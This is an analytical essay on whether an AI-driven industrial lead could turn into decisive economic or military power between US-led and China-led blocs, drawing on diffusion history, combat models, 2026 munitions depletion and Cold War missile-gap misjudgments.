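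The American case is better evidence. Between 1870 and 1914, Britain, France and Germany were scientifically ahead and built sophisticated machine tools, but the United States used such tools in far more industries to make interchangeable parts. Ding attributes this to training. Britain produced too few mechanical engineers, and Germany's were too far removed from industry. In the United States, the Morrill Act created land-grant universities, and within a few decades the number of universities had risen from fewer than 20 to more than 100, many with engineering programmes. Training can't explain all of the country's rise, because it also had a large home market and a fast-growing population, but the United States didn't need to invent the technology first.

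Catch-up growth after the Second World War also supports Ding. Japan, South Korea and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades, largely by adopting technology that already existed. But China's income per person is still only about a third of America's, and these countries were catching up while American companies were mostly free to sell to them. Post-war growth is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the leader tried hard to keep its technology to itself.

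### Would AI spread as slowly?

Ding warned in 2022 that AI might take about four decades to affect national productivity, which would mean the 2050s, counting from the advances of the 2010s. A delay was plausible because only 3 percent of American firms used AI in 2018, and because, according to the Council of Economic Advisers, much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s.

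Adoption has since been much faster than that history would suggest. The council reports that about 40 percent of American workers use generative AI at work, and that the share of businesses paying for AI rose from 7 percent in January 2023 to 45 percent. But companies can use AI without reorganising around it, and in September 2025 only about 10 percent of firms used it to produce goods or services. *AI's Economic Winners*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that the effects of generative AI had hardly begun to appear in American productivity. Given how fast adoption has been, four decades still looks too long.

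In Ding's account, technology spreads slowly because a country has to train engineers and connect them to industry. AGI could also remove this cause of delay by doing engineers' work at any factory that could afford to run it. Access to good AI and enough chips would then matter more than universities, and a rival could withhold AI and chips much more easily than it could stop people from going to college.

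*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) argues that analysts of China's rise pay too much attention to new inventions and too little to the ability to adopt them. If Ding is right about the next decade or so, the country that is better at adopting AI will gain more than the country that invents it. He has since judged the United States better placed to spread AI skills through its economy. But the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the United States ranks only 24th in the share of people using generative AI, behind countries such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. China's government has made adoption an explicit goal, and its "AI Plus" plan aims for 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, a commentator's blog post. AI use among larger Chinese enterprises was just over 30 percent in early 2026, so the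 2027 target looks ambitious if it is based on a similar measure.

### What an American-led bloc would need

For the leading country to outgrow the rest, machines would have to do nearly all physical work, and output would have to double every couple of years or faster. Otherwise, even a strict embargo would produce only an ordinary lead.

The bloc would also need to produce most of the world's output and stay together. Davidson says the United States and its allies already produce more than half. That is true at market exchange rates, but their share is smaller when output is adjusted for price differences between countries. By that measure, the European Union's share of world output fell from 27 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 2025, and China's economy is already larger than America's. Physical production matters more than prices here, so the bloc may not have a majority. American tariffs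 on allies also make it harder for the bloc to stay together.

China would have to fail to develop comparable AI, although its best models are only months behind. Chip controls would help only if good AI continued to need a lot of computing power. The bloc would have to block sales through third countries, many of which trade more with China than with any other country. Before breaking off trade, it would also need its own supply of the minerals and parts it now buys from China, or it would lose more than China would.

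### What a Chinese-led bloc would need

China would have its best chance of pulling ahead if factories turned out to be scarcer than good software. An industrial explosion depends on the capacity to build more machines, not on GDP. If China's capacity started at 30 and America's at 20, the same formula would put China's at three times America's after 25 years.

China would need AI good enough to run those factories and enough chips to run the AI, and it is weakest in chips. A shortage of talent is unlikely to hold it back, since about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations, compared with 32 percent for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

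A majority of world output would be harder to reach. China produces about a fifth of world output at market exchange rates, so it would have to quadruple its output relative to everyone else's or lead a bloc that included most of the developing world. Many developing countries also trade with the United States and would have little reason to choose between the two.

China would face the same problem with copying. Its companies let anyone download many of their best models, and they sell machinery worldwide. To outgrow its rivals, Beijing would have to stop much of this. It has more power over its companies than Washington has over its own, but it would give up customers and influence that it has spent years acquiring.

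The American and Chinese blocs might both outgrow everyone else without either outgrowing the other. In Coefficient Giving's model, a country's delay in automating depends on how expensive machines are compared with its workers. If the cost of machines halves every three years, a country where machines cost ten times as much relative to wages as in the leading economy automates about ten years later. If Chinese wages were a third of American ones and robots cost half as much in China, machines would cost 1.5 times as much relative to wages there, and China would lag by only 21 months. With output doubling every two years, a 21-month lag would leave China less than one doubling behind, while a ten-year lag would leave a country five doublings behind, or a factor of 32.

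## How could a production lead become power over a rival?

A country that outproduces its rival could build more weapons, withhold goods the rival needs, or undercut the rival's industries until they close. Extra weapons help most in a long war. Withholding goods works until the rival finds a substitute. Undercutting industries takes years, and tariffs can slow it further. Nuclear weapons also make it extremely dangerous to defeat a major power outright, however many drones the stronger side has.

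### Outproducing an enemy

The Second World War is the usual evidence that production wins wars. From 1939 to 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain built about 600,000 aircraft, while Germany, Japan and Italy built about 207,000. American military spending rose from 2 percent of GDP in 1940 to 42 percent in 1943.

| Aircraft built | 1940 | 1942 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6,086 | 47,836 | 96,318 |
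| Soviet Union | 10,565 | 25,436 | 40,246 |
| United Kingdom | 15,049 | 23,672 | 26,461 |
| Germany | 10,826 | 15,596 | 39,807 |
| Japan | 4,768 | 8,861 | 28,180 |

Production did not decide everything in the Second World War. Germany and Japan won most of their early campaigns, before the Allies, with their larger economies, had built up their forces. Germany built more aircraft in 1944 than in any other year, but by then it was short of fuel and trained pilots.

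A production lead takes time to affect a war because each side starts with the weapons it already has. Suppose Country A has 10,000 missiles and makes 1,000 a month, while Country B has 4,000 and makes 3,000 a month. Counting missiles already fired, B's total matches A's after three months and reaches 40,000 to A's 22,000 after a year, but that won't help B if A can win within the first three months. A country with a production lead would therefore benefit most if it built up its stockpile before a war began.

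### Lanchester's square law

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised a simple model of how numbers affect a battle. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives its main result in a few lines. R red units fight G green units, each red unit destroys r green units an hour, and each green unit destroys g red ones:

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other gives rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides shows that rR² − gG² stays constant. If it is positive at the start, red cannot run out of units first, so red wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

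Suppose red has 300 drones and green has 100. If red's effectiveness is 1, its strength is 300², or 90,000. Green's strength is 100² times its effectiveness, so its drones must be nine times as effective to fight to a draw. If they are only four times as effective, green's strength is 40,000 and red wins with about 224 drones left (the square root of 50,000).

Green wins instead if it can fight red's drones in three groups of 100, one at a time. Each group uses up 10,000 of green's 40,000 in fighting strength, which leaves green with 50 drones at the end. A smaller force with better weapons should therefore try to avoid one big battle, and the larger force should try to bring all its units together.

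MacKay also describes Lanchester's linear law, which covers forces that fire blindly into an area. A larger force then presents more targets, so its strength is proportional to its numbers, and a side outnumbered three to one needs weapons only three times as effective to match it.

### How well the law fits real battles

Lanchester's square law poorly fits the daily records of two large Second World War battles. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) found that none of the basic Lanchester laws fitted these records well or consistently did better than the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) also rejects the square and linear laws for that campaign.

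Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, found that the Soviet share of the losses at Kursk tended to be larger on days when the Soviet side had a larger advantage in numbers, the opposite of what the square law implies. The correlation between the ratio of losses and the ratio of forces was 0.70. From the fourth day on, the weight of small-arms ammunition that German troops fired was unrelated to how many German troops were fighting. Commanders may have sent more men where they expected heavier fighting, but Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the result.

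MacKay expects a poor fit because the model describes one continuous fight, while most real battles are a series of smaller engagements. Kirkpatrick (2021), in *How Important are Superior Numbers?*, finds a pattern closer to Lanchester's in the American Civil War, but only when counting the troops who fought rather than everyone in the army. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* that how an army uses its forces matters as much as how many it has, and increasingly so since 1900.

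Numbers still help, but the factor of nine is not a measured fact about war. In the wars between France and its enemies from 1792 to 1815, the larger army tended to win, although larger numbers also went with higher casualties.

Missile attacks work differently because the defender can shoot missiles down. If an attacker fires 100 missiles and the defender has 80 interceptors that never miss, 20 missiles get through. If the attacker fires 200, 120 get through, six times as many. A production lead in missiles could therefore matter a great deal once the other side runs low on interceptors.

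### Drones and ships

Ukrainian officials put their country's drone output in 2024 at about 2.2 million, roughly seven times the number of aircraft the United States built in the Second World War. Most were small, cheap machines that flew once. Drones made it very dangerous for either army to advance, but Russia was also building them in huge numbers, so neither side gained a decisive advantage.

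Mass-producing a drone that works in one war might not help in another. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* points out that the small drones that mattered so much in Ukraine were no use to the United States against Iran, because they fly only about 20 miles. They couldn't cross the Taiwan Strait either, which is about 80 miles wide at its narrowest. The American LUCAS drone, a copy of an Iranian design, flies roughly 500 miles and costs $35,000. The United States could buy 74 LUCAS drones for the $2.6 million price of one JASSM, a stealthy air-launched cruise missile, and together they would carry about three times as much explosive. But air defences would shoot many of them down, and a 40-pound warhead can't replace a 1,000-pound one against a strong building.

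China has an enormous lead in shipbuilding. The US Office of Naval Intelligence estimated in 2023 that Chinese shipyards could build about 23 million tons of shipping a year and American yards less than 100,000, a ratio of more than 230 to one. The ratio overstates China's military advantage, because Chinese yards use most of that capacity to build tankers and container ships.

The navies are much closer in size. In 2024 China had more than 370 warships and submarines and the United States had just under 300, though the American ships were larger on average. If both fleets met in a single battle, under the square law each American ship would have to be about 1.6 times as effective as a Chinese ship for the fleets to be evenly matched. With only half the US fleet present, which is plausible for a navy that patrols several oceans, each would have to be about six times as effective. In a long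 war China could also use its merchant yards to repair damaged warships and build simple transports, while the United States has few such yards.

### What the 2026 Iran war did to American stocks

US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 39 days between the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran in February 2026 and a ceasefire. They used up large parts of their stocks of Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, and of Tomahawk cruise missiles. The true stocks are secret, so the table gives CSIS's estimates of stocks and use, as reported in *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026). The production rates and replacement times come from Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*.

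| Weapon | Stock before the war | Used in 39 days | Recent output per year | Planned capacity per year | Back to pre-war stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 2,330 | 1,060 to 1,430 | About 650, half of it for other countries | 2,000 | In three years or more |
| THAAD | About 360 | 190 to 290 | 96 | 400 | End of 2029 |
| Tomahawk | About 3,000 | At least 1,000 | Fewer than 200 | More than 1,000 | Late 2030 |

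In November 2026, Al-Monitor's *Pentagon lacks unified plan to rebuild stockpiles drained by Iran war* reported estimates that nearly 80 percent of the THAAD interceptors were gone, which is the top of CSIS's range.

At recent production rates, with half of new Patriot missiles going abroad, the United States would need about 3.3 to 4.4 years to replace the ones it fired. At the planned rate of 2,000 a year, with none exported, it would need six to nine months. A production lead could therefore let a country restock years sooner between two wars.

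More money would not help much in the short run. CSIS estimates that about 52 months pass between Congress funding a batch of missiles and the last one arriving. The Pentagon needs several months to sign a contract, the manufacturer now needs about three years to deliver the first missile, and the rest take another year. GAO's *DOD Munitions*, an audit for Congress, found in November 2026 that the Pentagon also had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what its forces need.

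The shortage didn't stop the war. Once American aircraft had destroyed much of Iran's air defence, they could fly closer and drop guided bombs that cost less than $100,000 each. Iran's attacks also fell. By CSIS's count, Iran launched more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in the first four days, but a week into the war its missile launches were down 90 percent and its drone launches 83 percent. Armies have coped with shortages before. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, notes that American units in Korea rationed ammunition in 1952 until new production arrived, and that the United States later converted nuclear cruise missiles to conventional use when other munitions ran short.

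Cheap bombs would be a worse substitute against China, which has strong air defences and thousands of missiles. CSIS and Park both see several years of increased risk in the western Pacific, although Park says China's lack of recent combat experience may help to deter it. The Iran war shows that American industry is slow to replace advanced missiles, but it is unclear whether Chinese industry would be faster, because China has not fought a comparable campaign and reveals little about its stocks.

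### Converting civilian factories

A productivity lead in cars or phones becomes military power only when factories switch to weapons. This took years even in the Second World War. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and didn't reach its peak rate of about one bomber an hour until 1944.

A recent American failure suggests that more automation won't necessarily make the switch easier. The US Army spent almost $500 million on a highly automated plant in Mesquite, Texas, that was supposed to make metal parts for 30,000 artillery shells a month. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) reports that the contractor started work in November 2022 and had made no acceptable parts by March 2026. The contractor had bought equipment designed for an older shell and tried to adapt it to a newer, slightly longer and heavier one. The Army accepted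 the risk because it expected adapting the available machines to be faster than ordering new ones.

Total American shell production still rose from 14,000 to 36,000 a month, although the goal had been 100,000 by October 2025. In *AI 2027*, car factories switch to making robots within months. If adapting machinery from one shell to another can go this badly, that switch would need extraordinarily good engineering, which superintelligent AI might supply but ordinary industrial robots would not.

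The United States also has less spare capacity than it once did. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* traces this to the end of the Cold War, when the Pentagon told its suppliers to merge or diversify. The number of large aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to 5, and the remaining firms organised their factories for steady peacetime production.

Civilian factories could switch to making small drones much more easily than guided missiles, because small drones use the same motors, batteries and cameras as consumer products. A country that makes millions of electric scooters and phones could start building drones quickly. China would benefit more from this than the United States, at least with today's factories. Guided missiles need parts that few civilian factories make, so a general lead in manufacturing would help with them only after several years.

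### Robots as soldiers

Most industrial robots would be useless in battle. An arm bolted to a factory floor contributes to military power through what it makes. Legged and humanoid robots can move around, but there is little evidence that they are useful weapons.

Robbins (2026), who heads a trade association for makers of drones and robots, told a congressional subcommittee that China's army was already using robot dogs in exercises and practice assaults. In a 2024 exercise with Cambodia, Chinese troops displayed a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back. Such exercises don't show whether the robots can survive enemy fire, tell soldiers from civilians, or keep working without a radio link to their operators. Robbins also has a commercial interest in alarming Congress about Chinese competitors.

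Claims about humanoid soldiers are predictions, and the one in the headline of CBS News' *Humanoid robot soldiers likely only 5-10 years away* comes from a Chinese robot developer. A cheap flying drone will often be a better buy. EngineAI's basic humanoid costs about three quarters as much as a LUCAS drone but can't carry a warhead 500 miles. Humanoids might make more sense for jobs such as loading trucks, clearing buildings or repairing equipment under fire, though today's are mostly too clumsy even for those.

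### Withholding supplies

A country can also gain power over its rival by making a part the rival can't replace. CSIS's *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild* points out that no major U.S. company mass-produces industrial robots. It adds that the United States buys most of its precision sensors, servo motors (which move a robot's joints) and speed reducers (gears that slow and strengthen that movement) from Japan, Germany and, increasingly, China. It also cites an industry estimate that Chinese firms control more than 60 percent of the global supply chain for humanoid robot parts.

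A threat to cut off parts works if other suppliers can't quickly expand, the buyer has little in stock, and the seller can stop third countries from reselling the parts. Japanese and German suppliers could replace some Chinese robot joints, so China has less leverage with joints than with magnets, where it dominates both mining and processing. The United States has similar leverage through chips, since China's humanoid makers still rely on Nvidia.

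Stockpiles delay the effects of an embargo. If a country loses a supplier that meets 60 percent of its needs, six months' supply in storage lets it carry on as normal for ten months (6 ÷ 0.6). If a new source takes three years to build, the country then has to manage for 26 months with 40 percent of what it normally uses. The government would presumably send the remaining parts to weapons factories first, so civilian production would suffer most. Such an embargo might slow a rival's growth considerably without disarming it.

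Stockpiles would run out sooner during an industrial explosion. If production doubled every year, a stockpile that would last a year at the starting rate of use would last about nine months, and a three-year stockpile about 19 months. Fast growth would therefore leave a country more exposed to an embargo, even if it were far ahead in AI.

A threat to cut off supplies gradually weakens as the target finds substitutes. Japan's conquests in 1942 cut the United States off from about 90 percent of its natural rubber, but within about three years American plants were making enough synthetic rubber to meet most of the country's needs. Japan had been getting about 90 percent of its rare earths from China when China held back shipments in 2010. Japan financed a mine in Australia and learned to use less, and a decade later China's share was around 60 percent. Progress was slow because Chinese rare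 earths soon became available again and were cheaper. A permanent embargo would have given Japan a much stronger reason to hurry.

A seller that withholds supplies can therefore lose its leverage. It also loses sales and may face retaliation. If China withheld magnets and the United States withheld chips, the advantage would go to whichever country could hold out longer. Neither embargo would immediately disable machines already in use, but spare parts would eventually become a problem.

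### Undercutting a rival's industry

Cheap exports can weaken a rival in peacetime. Suppose a machine costs $100 to make in the United States and $50 in a heavily automated Chinese factory. A 100 percent tariff would protect the American maker at home, but customers in Brazil or Indonesia would still buy the Chinese machine. The American firm would then have a smaller market, less money for research and higher costs per machine, so it would fall further behind.

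Robbins says this has already happened with drones. He argues that Chinese companies, with government support, drove out American makers of commercial drones by selling below cost, and that they are now doing the same with robots. He represents companies that compete with them, so I would treat his account of their methods with some caution, but Chinese firms do dominate the market for small commercial drones. This had military consequences, since Russia and Ukraine both came to rely on Chinese parts for the drones they used against each other. CSIS describes a related pattern in solar panels, an early American success that other countries went on to produce on a large scale.

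Losing an industry matters militarily only if that industry serves both civilian and military purposes (is "dual-use"), or shares skills and suppliers with one that does. Losing shipyards would harm a navy far more than losing furniture factories. The rival would also gain something from buying cheap robots, because they would make its remaining factories more productive. The seller may make very little money, as the fall in profits at China's electric car makers shows.

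Third countries could depend on the leader for machines, spare parts and software. The leader's power over them would depend on what it sells. A solar panel keeps producing electricity for decades after delivery, but a cloud company can shut off an AI service in an afternoon. American AI companies might therefore have more immediate leverage over foreign customers than Chinese robot makers, unless those customers can switch to an open Chinese model that runs on their own computers.

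A country that depends on another economically won't necessarily obey it. In 2020 China restricted imports of Australian coal, barley, wine and other goods during a political dispute. Australian exporters found other buyers for much of what they could no longer sell to China, though wine producers suffered badly, and the Australian government did not give in to China's demands.

A production shortage can also reduce a country's influence. After the Iran war, American officials reportedly told Japan that its order of 400 Tomahawks might arrive late, and Switzerland threatened to buy a different air defence system when it learned that its Patriots might be delayed. Saudi Arabia was still waiting for some of the 360 THAAD interceptors it ordered in 2017. A country that could deliver weapons in months would appeal to all of these customers, although few American allies would buy missiles from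 China.

### Nuclear weapons

A country that has fallen behind in production may still be able to destroy its rival's cities. China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025 and the United States had several thousand. If 200 Chinese warheads survived an American attack and American defences stopped 90 percent of them, 20 would still reach their targets. An American leader could safely ignore China's missiles only if the production lead provided almost perfect defences or a reliable way of finding every missile first. If China had the lead instead, it would face an even larger American arsenal.

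Such a lead could weaken this protection over time. A country that built hundreds of thousands of interceptors, satellites and underwater drones might stop more missiles and track more submarines. The weaker side could respond with decoys and additional warheads, which are probably cheaper than the defences against them, but it would have less industry to build them. No country has reached these production levels, so there is no evidence on how this contest would end.

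Nuclear threats are most believable when a country's survival is at stake. Few people would expect a government to start a nuclear war over an island or a blockade, let alone over the bankruptcy of its robot makers. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it collapsed in 1991. They had deterred invasion throughout the Cold War, but they couldn't repair its economy or keep its allies from leaving.

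## Which signs would show that a decisive gap is opening?

The earliest signs would appear in factories, where robots would cost less than the labour they replace, work for hours without help and do most of the work of building more robots. GDP and trade shares would change later, perhaps too late for a rival to respond. No single sign would be enough. Americans have three times wrongly expected a rival to overtake them because it was advancing quickly in one area: Soviet missiles, then Soviet economic growth and Japanese industry.

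### Why growth says more than size

Suppose two countries each have a million robots. Country C had 800,000 two years ago and 900,000 last year, while Country D had 250,000 and then 500,000. If C keeps adding 100,000 a year and D keeps doubling, in two years C will have 1.2 million robots and D will have 4 million, a gap that comparing only their current stocks would not reveal.

Growth rates can mislead too, especially when the starting number is small. China expected to make nearly eight times as many humanoids in 2026 as in 2025, which means doubling about every four months, but most humanoids still do no practical work. Davidson and Hadshar point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years, and people ran the factories that made them. A two-year doubling time therefore doesn't prove that machines are building machines. A stronger sign would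 be a stock of several million robots doubling in less than two years, then doubling again even faster.

A growing lead is most dangerous when it grows faster than the rival can respond. An American missile order, for example, takes about 52 months from funding to final delivery. If the leader's advantage doubled in that time, the rival's new weapons would face a lead twice as large as the one they were meant to counter. Doubling that fast would require the ratio between the two countries' output to grow by about 17 percent a year (2^(12/52) ≈ 1.17). China's lead in industrial robots widened by only about 7 percent in 2025, assuming no robots wore out.

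### Early signs and late ones

GDP is a late sign because a new sector starts small. Suppose robot-run factories make up 1 percent of an economy and double their output every year, while the rest of the economy doesn't grow. GDP grows by about 1 percent in the first year, 2 percent in the second and 4 percent in the third, which could look like an ordinary recovery. Growth doesn't reach 7 percent until the fourth year, and by then the sector is 16 times its original size.

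Robot counts are somewhat better. The International Federation of Robotics publishes its figures about nine months after the end of the year they cover. If the number of robots were doubling every year, there would already be 68 percent more of them than the report counted by the time it came out.

Robot costs, reliability and orders should change first, since companies won't buy many robots until the machines are cheap and dependable. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) suggests watching similar signs for AI, including the cost of running models, delays to data centres and cuts in companies' spending plans.

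Government plans are weaker evidence of real adoption than repeat orders from private companies that pay the full price. *The Deployment Gap* (Cheung, 2026) describes a national drive that China began in June 2026 to move humanoids out of laboratories and into factories, warehouses, hospitals and shops. The drive could be an early sign of adoption, but it mainly shows what officials want.

### Where the thresholds come from

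Few analysts have said how far any of these signs would have to move to show a decisive gap. Binder's model of an automated American economy gives one figure for electricity, with energy output at first doubling in about four years, or growing 19 percent a year. JPMorganChase reports that since 2019 China has added more than 2,500 terawatt-hours of yearly generation and the United States 221. Generation has therefore grown about 4.5 percent a year in China and less than 1 percent in the United States, both far below the rate in Binder's model.

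Simple models can give rough thresholds for the other signs. For a country to make 32 times as many robots (five doublings) with the same number of people, the human hours needed for each robot would have to fall by about 97 percent. Those hours include the work of miners and parts makers, so a company could fully automate final assembly and still be far from the threshold.

The same target implies a minimum reliability. If each robot runs for T minutes and a person then needs ten minutes to get it going again, one person can look after (T + 10) ÷ 10 robots. For one person to look after 32, each robot would have to run for a little over five hours between stops.

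The natural threshold for cost is that a robot pays for itself within a year, roughly the doubling time that Davidson and Hadshar expect. A robot that works around the clock at half a person's speed does the work of one and a half people. If an American worker earns $40,000 a year, the robot could cost up to $60,000 and still meet that threshold, ignoring repairs and electricity. Where wages are a third as high, the limit would be $20,000.

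Davidson and Hadshar cite Goldman Sachs estimates that robot costs recently fell by 40 percent a year, rather than the 15 to 20 percent the bank had forecast. At the faster rate, costs halve in about 16 months. But EngineAI's basic humanoid costs less than $60,000 and can't do a factory worker's job, so a low price is a weak sign of a gap until the robots are reliable.

Dependence on a rival's parts matters if stockpiles would run out before new suppliers were ready. If a country has stored enough parts for six months of normal use and needs three years to replace the rival's supply, it can get through an embargo without a shortage only if the rival supplies less than about 17 percent of its needs (6 ÷ 36).

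Factories have much less time to convert to weapons production once a war has begun. The United States used about half of its Patriot interceptors in 39 days of war with Iran, and at that rate the whole stock would have lasted two to three months. A factory that took longer than that to convert would be too late to prevent a shortage.

The tables mark thresholds from these simple models as "derived". They are only rough guides, and different assumptions would change them considerably.

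**Early signs**

| Sign | What it measures | Who publishes it | Delay | Change that would matter | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | Price of a robot compared with the wages it saves | Makers, banks, market researchers | Weeks to months | Pays for itself within a year (derived) | Prices leave out repairs and supervision |
| Orders | Robots that customers have agreed to buy | Companies, trade associations | Months | A year's orders exceed 41% of the robot stock, enough to double it in two years (derived) | Subsidies can create orders for robots nobody needs |
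| Reliability | Hours worked without human help | Nobody regularly; makers show demonstrations | Varies | More than five hours between ten-minute stops (derived) | Makers choose their best runs, and a remote operator may be helping |
| Robots built by robots | Share of the work of making robots that machines do | Nobody | Unknown | Human hours per robot fall by 97% (derived) | Suppliers may still make the parts by hand |
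| New power capacity | Growth in electricity supply | Energy ministries and agencies | One to two months | Generation grows 19% a year (Binder) | Solar plants produce well below their rated capacity |
| Reliance on the rival's parts | Share of key parts that the rival supplies | Customs offices; engineers who take machines apart | Months | Falls below about 17% (derived) | Parts can arrive through third countries |

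**Late signs**

| Sign | What it measures | Who publishes it | Delay | Change that would matter | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot doubling time | Growth of the robot stock | IFR | About nine months after the year ends | Less than two years and still falling (derived); about one year in an industrial explosion (Davidson and Hadshar) | Idle robots count as much as busy ones |
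| Conversion to military output | Time from an order to usable weapons | Auditors and defence ministries, occasionally | Often years | Less than three months (derived) | Success with simple drones says little about missiles |
| Manufacturing output per worker | Value produced per worker or per hour | Statistics offices, OECD | Months, with later revisions | Grows 17% a year faster than the rival's, if both workforces stay the same size (derived) | Falling prices can hide rising production |
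| GDP | Total output | Statistics offices, OECD | Months, with later revisions | The leader's bloc passes half of world output (Davidson) | Includes rents and legal fees, and shifts with exchange rates |
| Trade shares | Share of world exports | Customs offices, World Trade Organization | Months to a year | No clear threshold | A country can gain sales by selling at a loss |

Even an accurate measure of capacity can mislead if nobody knows how much of that capacity is in use. China has 31.9 gigawatts of data centres, more than half the American total. But JPMorganChase cites estimates that as many as 80 percent of China's data centres may be idle, because China can build them more easily than it can get advanced chips to fill them.

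### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. That October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence soon concluded that Moscow could have 500 ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

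In an estimate reprinted in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, analysts also asked a question much like Bostrom's: whether rapid deployment in 1961 could give Soviet leaders enough of an advantage to "impose their will" on the United States.

The forecasts for 1961 and 1963 were far too high until satellite photographs improved them. The figures for 1960 come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a May 1961 memo, and the September 1961 figures come from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Some estimates are for missiles and others are for launchers.

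| Estimate | For mid-1961 | For mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies, December 1957 | Up to 500 | |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Intelligence agencies, September 1961 | 10 to 25 (for September) | 75 to 125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |
| Later figures | 4 | 105 to 120 (October) |

The later figure of four missiles comes from Day's *Of myths and missiles*, and the October 1963 figure comes from a subsequent estimate published by the State Department. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the first American ICBM was ready for use in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one, and the Soviet Union never had more ICBMs deployed than the United States during the supposed gap.

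American analysts understood the Soviet missile tests quite well but wrongly inferred mass production from them. A draft briefing from February 1961, included in the CIA history, expresses confidence about the missile's range and design but calls the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". The drafter would have preferred to give no numbers, but the weapon seemed too important to leave them out. The first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better model.

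Secrecy made this hard to discover. American agencies couldn't see most of the Soviet Union, so they didn't treat a failure to find missile sites as proof that there were none. That was reasonable, but it meant that a lack of evidence could never lower the estimate. The CIA consulted 40 outside advisers in 1958 and 1959, but they didn't help much because they lacked the same evidence.

Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, also blame self-interest. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, gave the highest estimates. But even the Army and Navy expected more than ten times as many missiles as Day counts, so bias can't be the main explanation. Khrushchev made the overestimates worse by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles "like sausages". The Arms Control Association notes that participants in the public debate also compared the number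 of missiles the Soviet Union *could* build with the number the United States *planned* to build. The Defense Department did not present estimates of the probable Soviet force until January 1960.

The first successful spy satellite mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. Satellite photographs confirmed that the Soviets had few ICBMs, but also that US intelligence agencies had been about right to estimate 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. American analysts had exaggerated the number of ICBMs, where they had the least evidence.

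The United States began expanding its weapons programmes before it corrected its overestimate of Soviet missiles. According to Bird and Bird, the Soviet successes of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and to fund science education and student aid. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reported that his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said soon after taking office that the Soviet Union probably had no more ICBMs than the United States. The new administration still backed the Minuteman missile, and the United States eventually built 1,000 of them.

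### Soviet growth

Americans once feared that the Soviet economy would overtake theirs. In 1959 CIA director Allen Dulles warned Congress that if Soviet industry kept growing by 8 or 9 percent a year, the gap would be "dangerously narrowed" by 1970. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) recounts how Kennedy, during the 1960 election campaign, put Soviet output at 44 percent of American output and imagined it rising to 60, 70, then 90 percent. Khrushchev promised to pass the United States in output per person by about 1970.

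Economists expected the same thing more slowly. Paul Samuelson's 1961 textbook put Soviet output at about half the American level and forecast that it would overtake the United States between 1984 and 1997. By the 1980 edition, the dates were 2002 to 2012, according to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010). The earliest date was 23 years away in 1961 and still 22 years away in 1980. Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?* describes research by David Levy and Sandra Peart that found similar overconfidence in competing textbooks.

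The CIA's later figures show that the gap closed very little. In 1970 the CIA estimated that Soviet output had risen from 48 percent of the American level in 1961 to 51 percent in 1969. In a later series, it fell from 58 percent in 1975 to 55 percent in the early 1980s. These figures are probably still too high, but the popular claim that the CIA overstated the Soviet economy threefold has weak support.

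Small errors in growth rates greatly change such forecasts. If a country with half its rival's output grows by 6 percent a year and the rival by 3 percent, it catches up in 24 years. At 4 percent growth, it needs 72 years. Dulles and others had extrapolated from some of the best years the Soviet economy ever had. A less alarming CIA study from 1954 forecast growth of 4.2 or 5.2 percent a year until 1975. The agency later estimated growth for those years at 5.1 percent.

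A slowdown in Soviet industrial productivity growth was also an early sign of trouble. According to Noren's *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, analysts found that output from a given amount of labour and machinery grew by nearly 5 percent a year from 1954 to 1960, but by only about 2 percent a year from 1961 to 1963. The Soviet Union couldn't keep adding workers and machines at the old pace, so the CIA concluded in 1964 that growth would probably stay slower.

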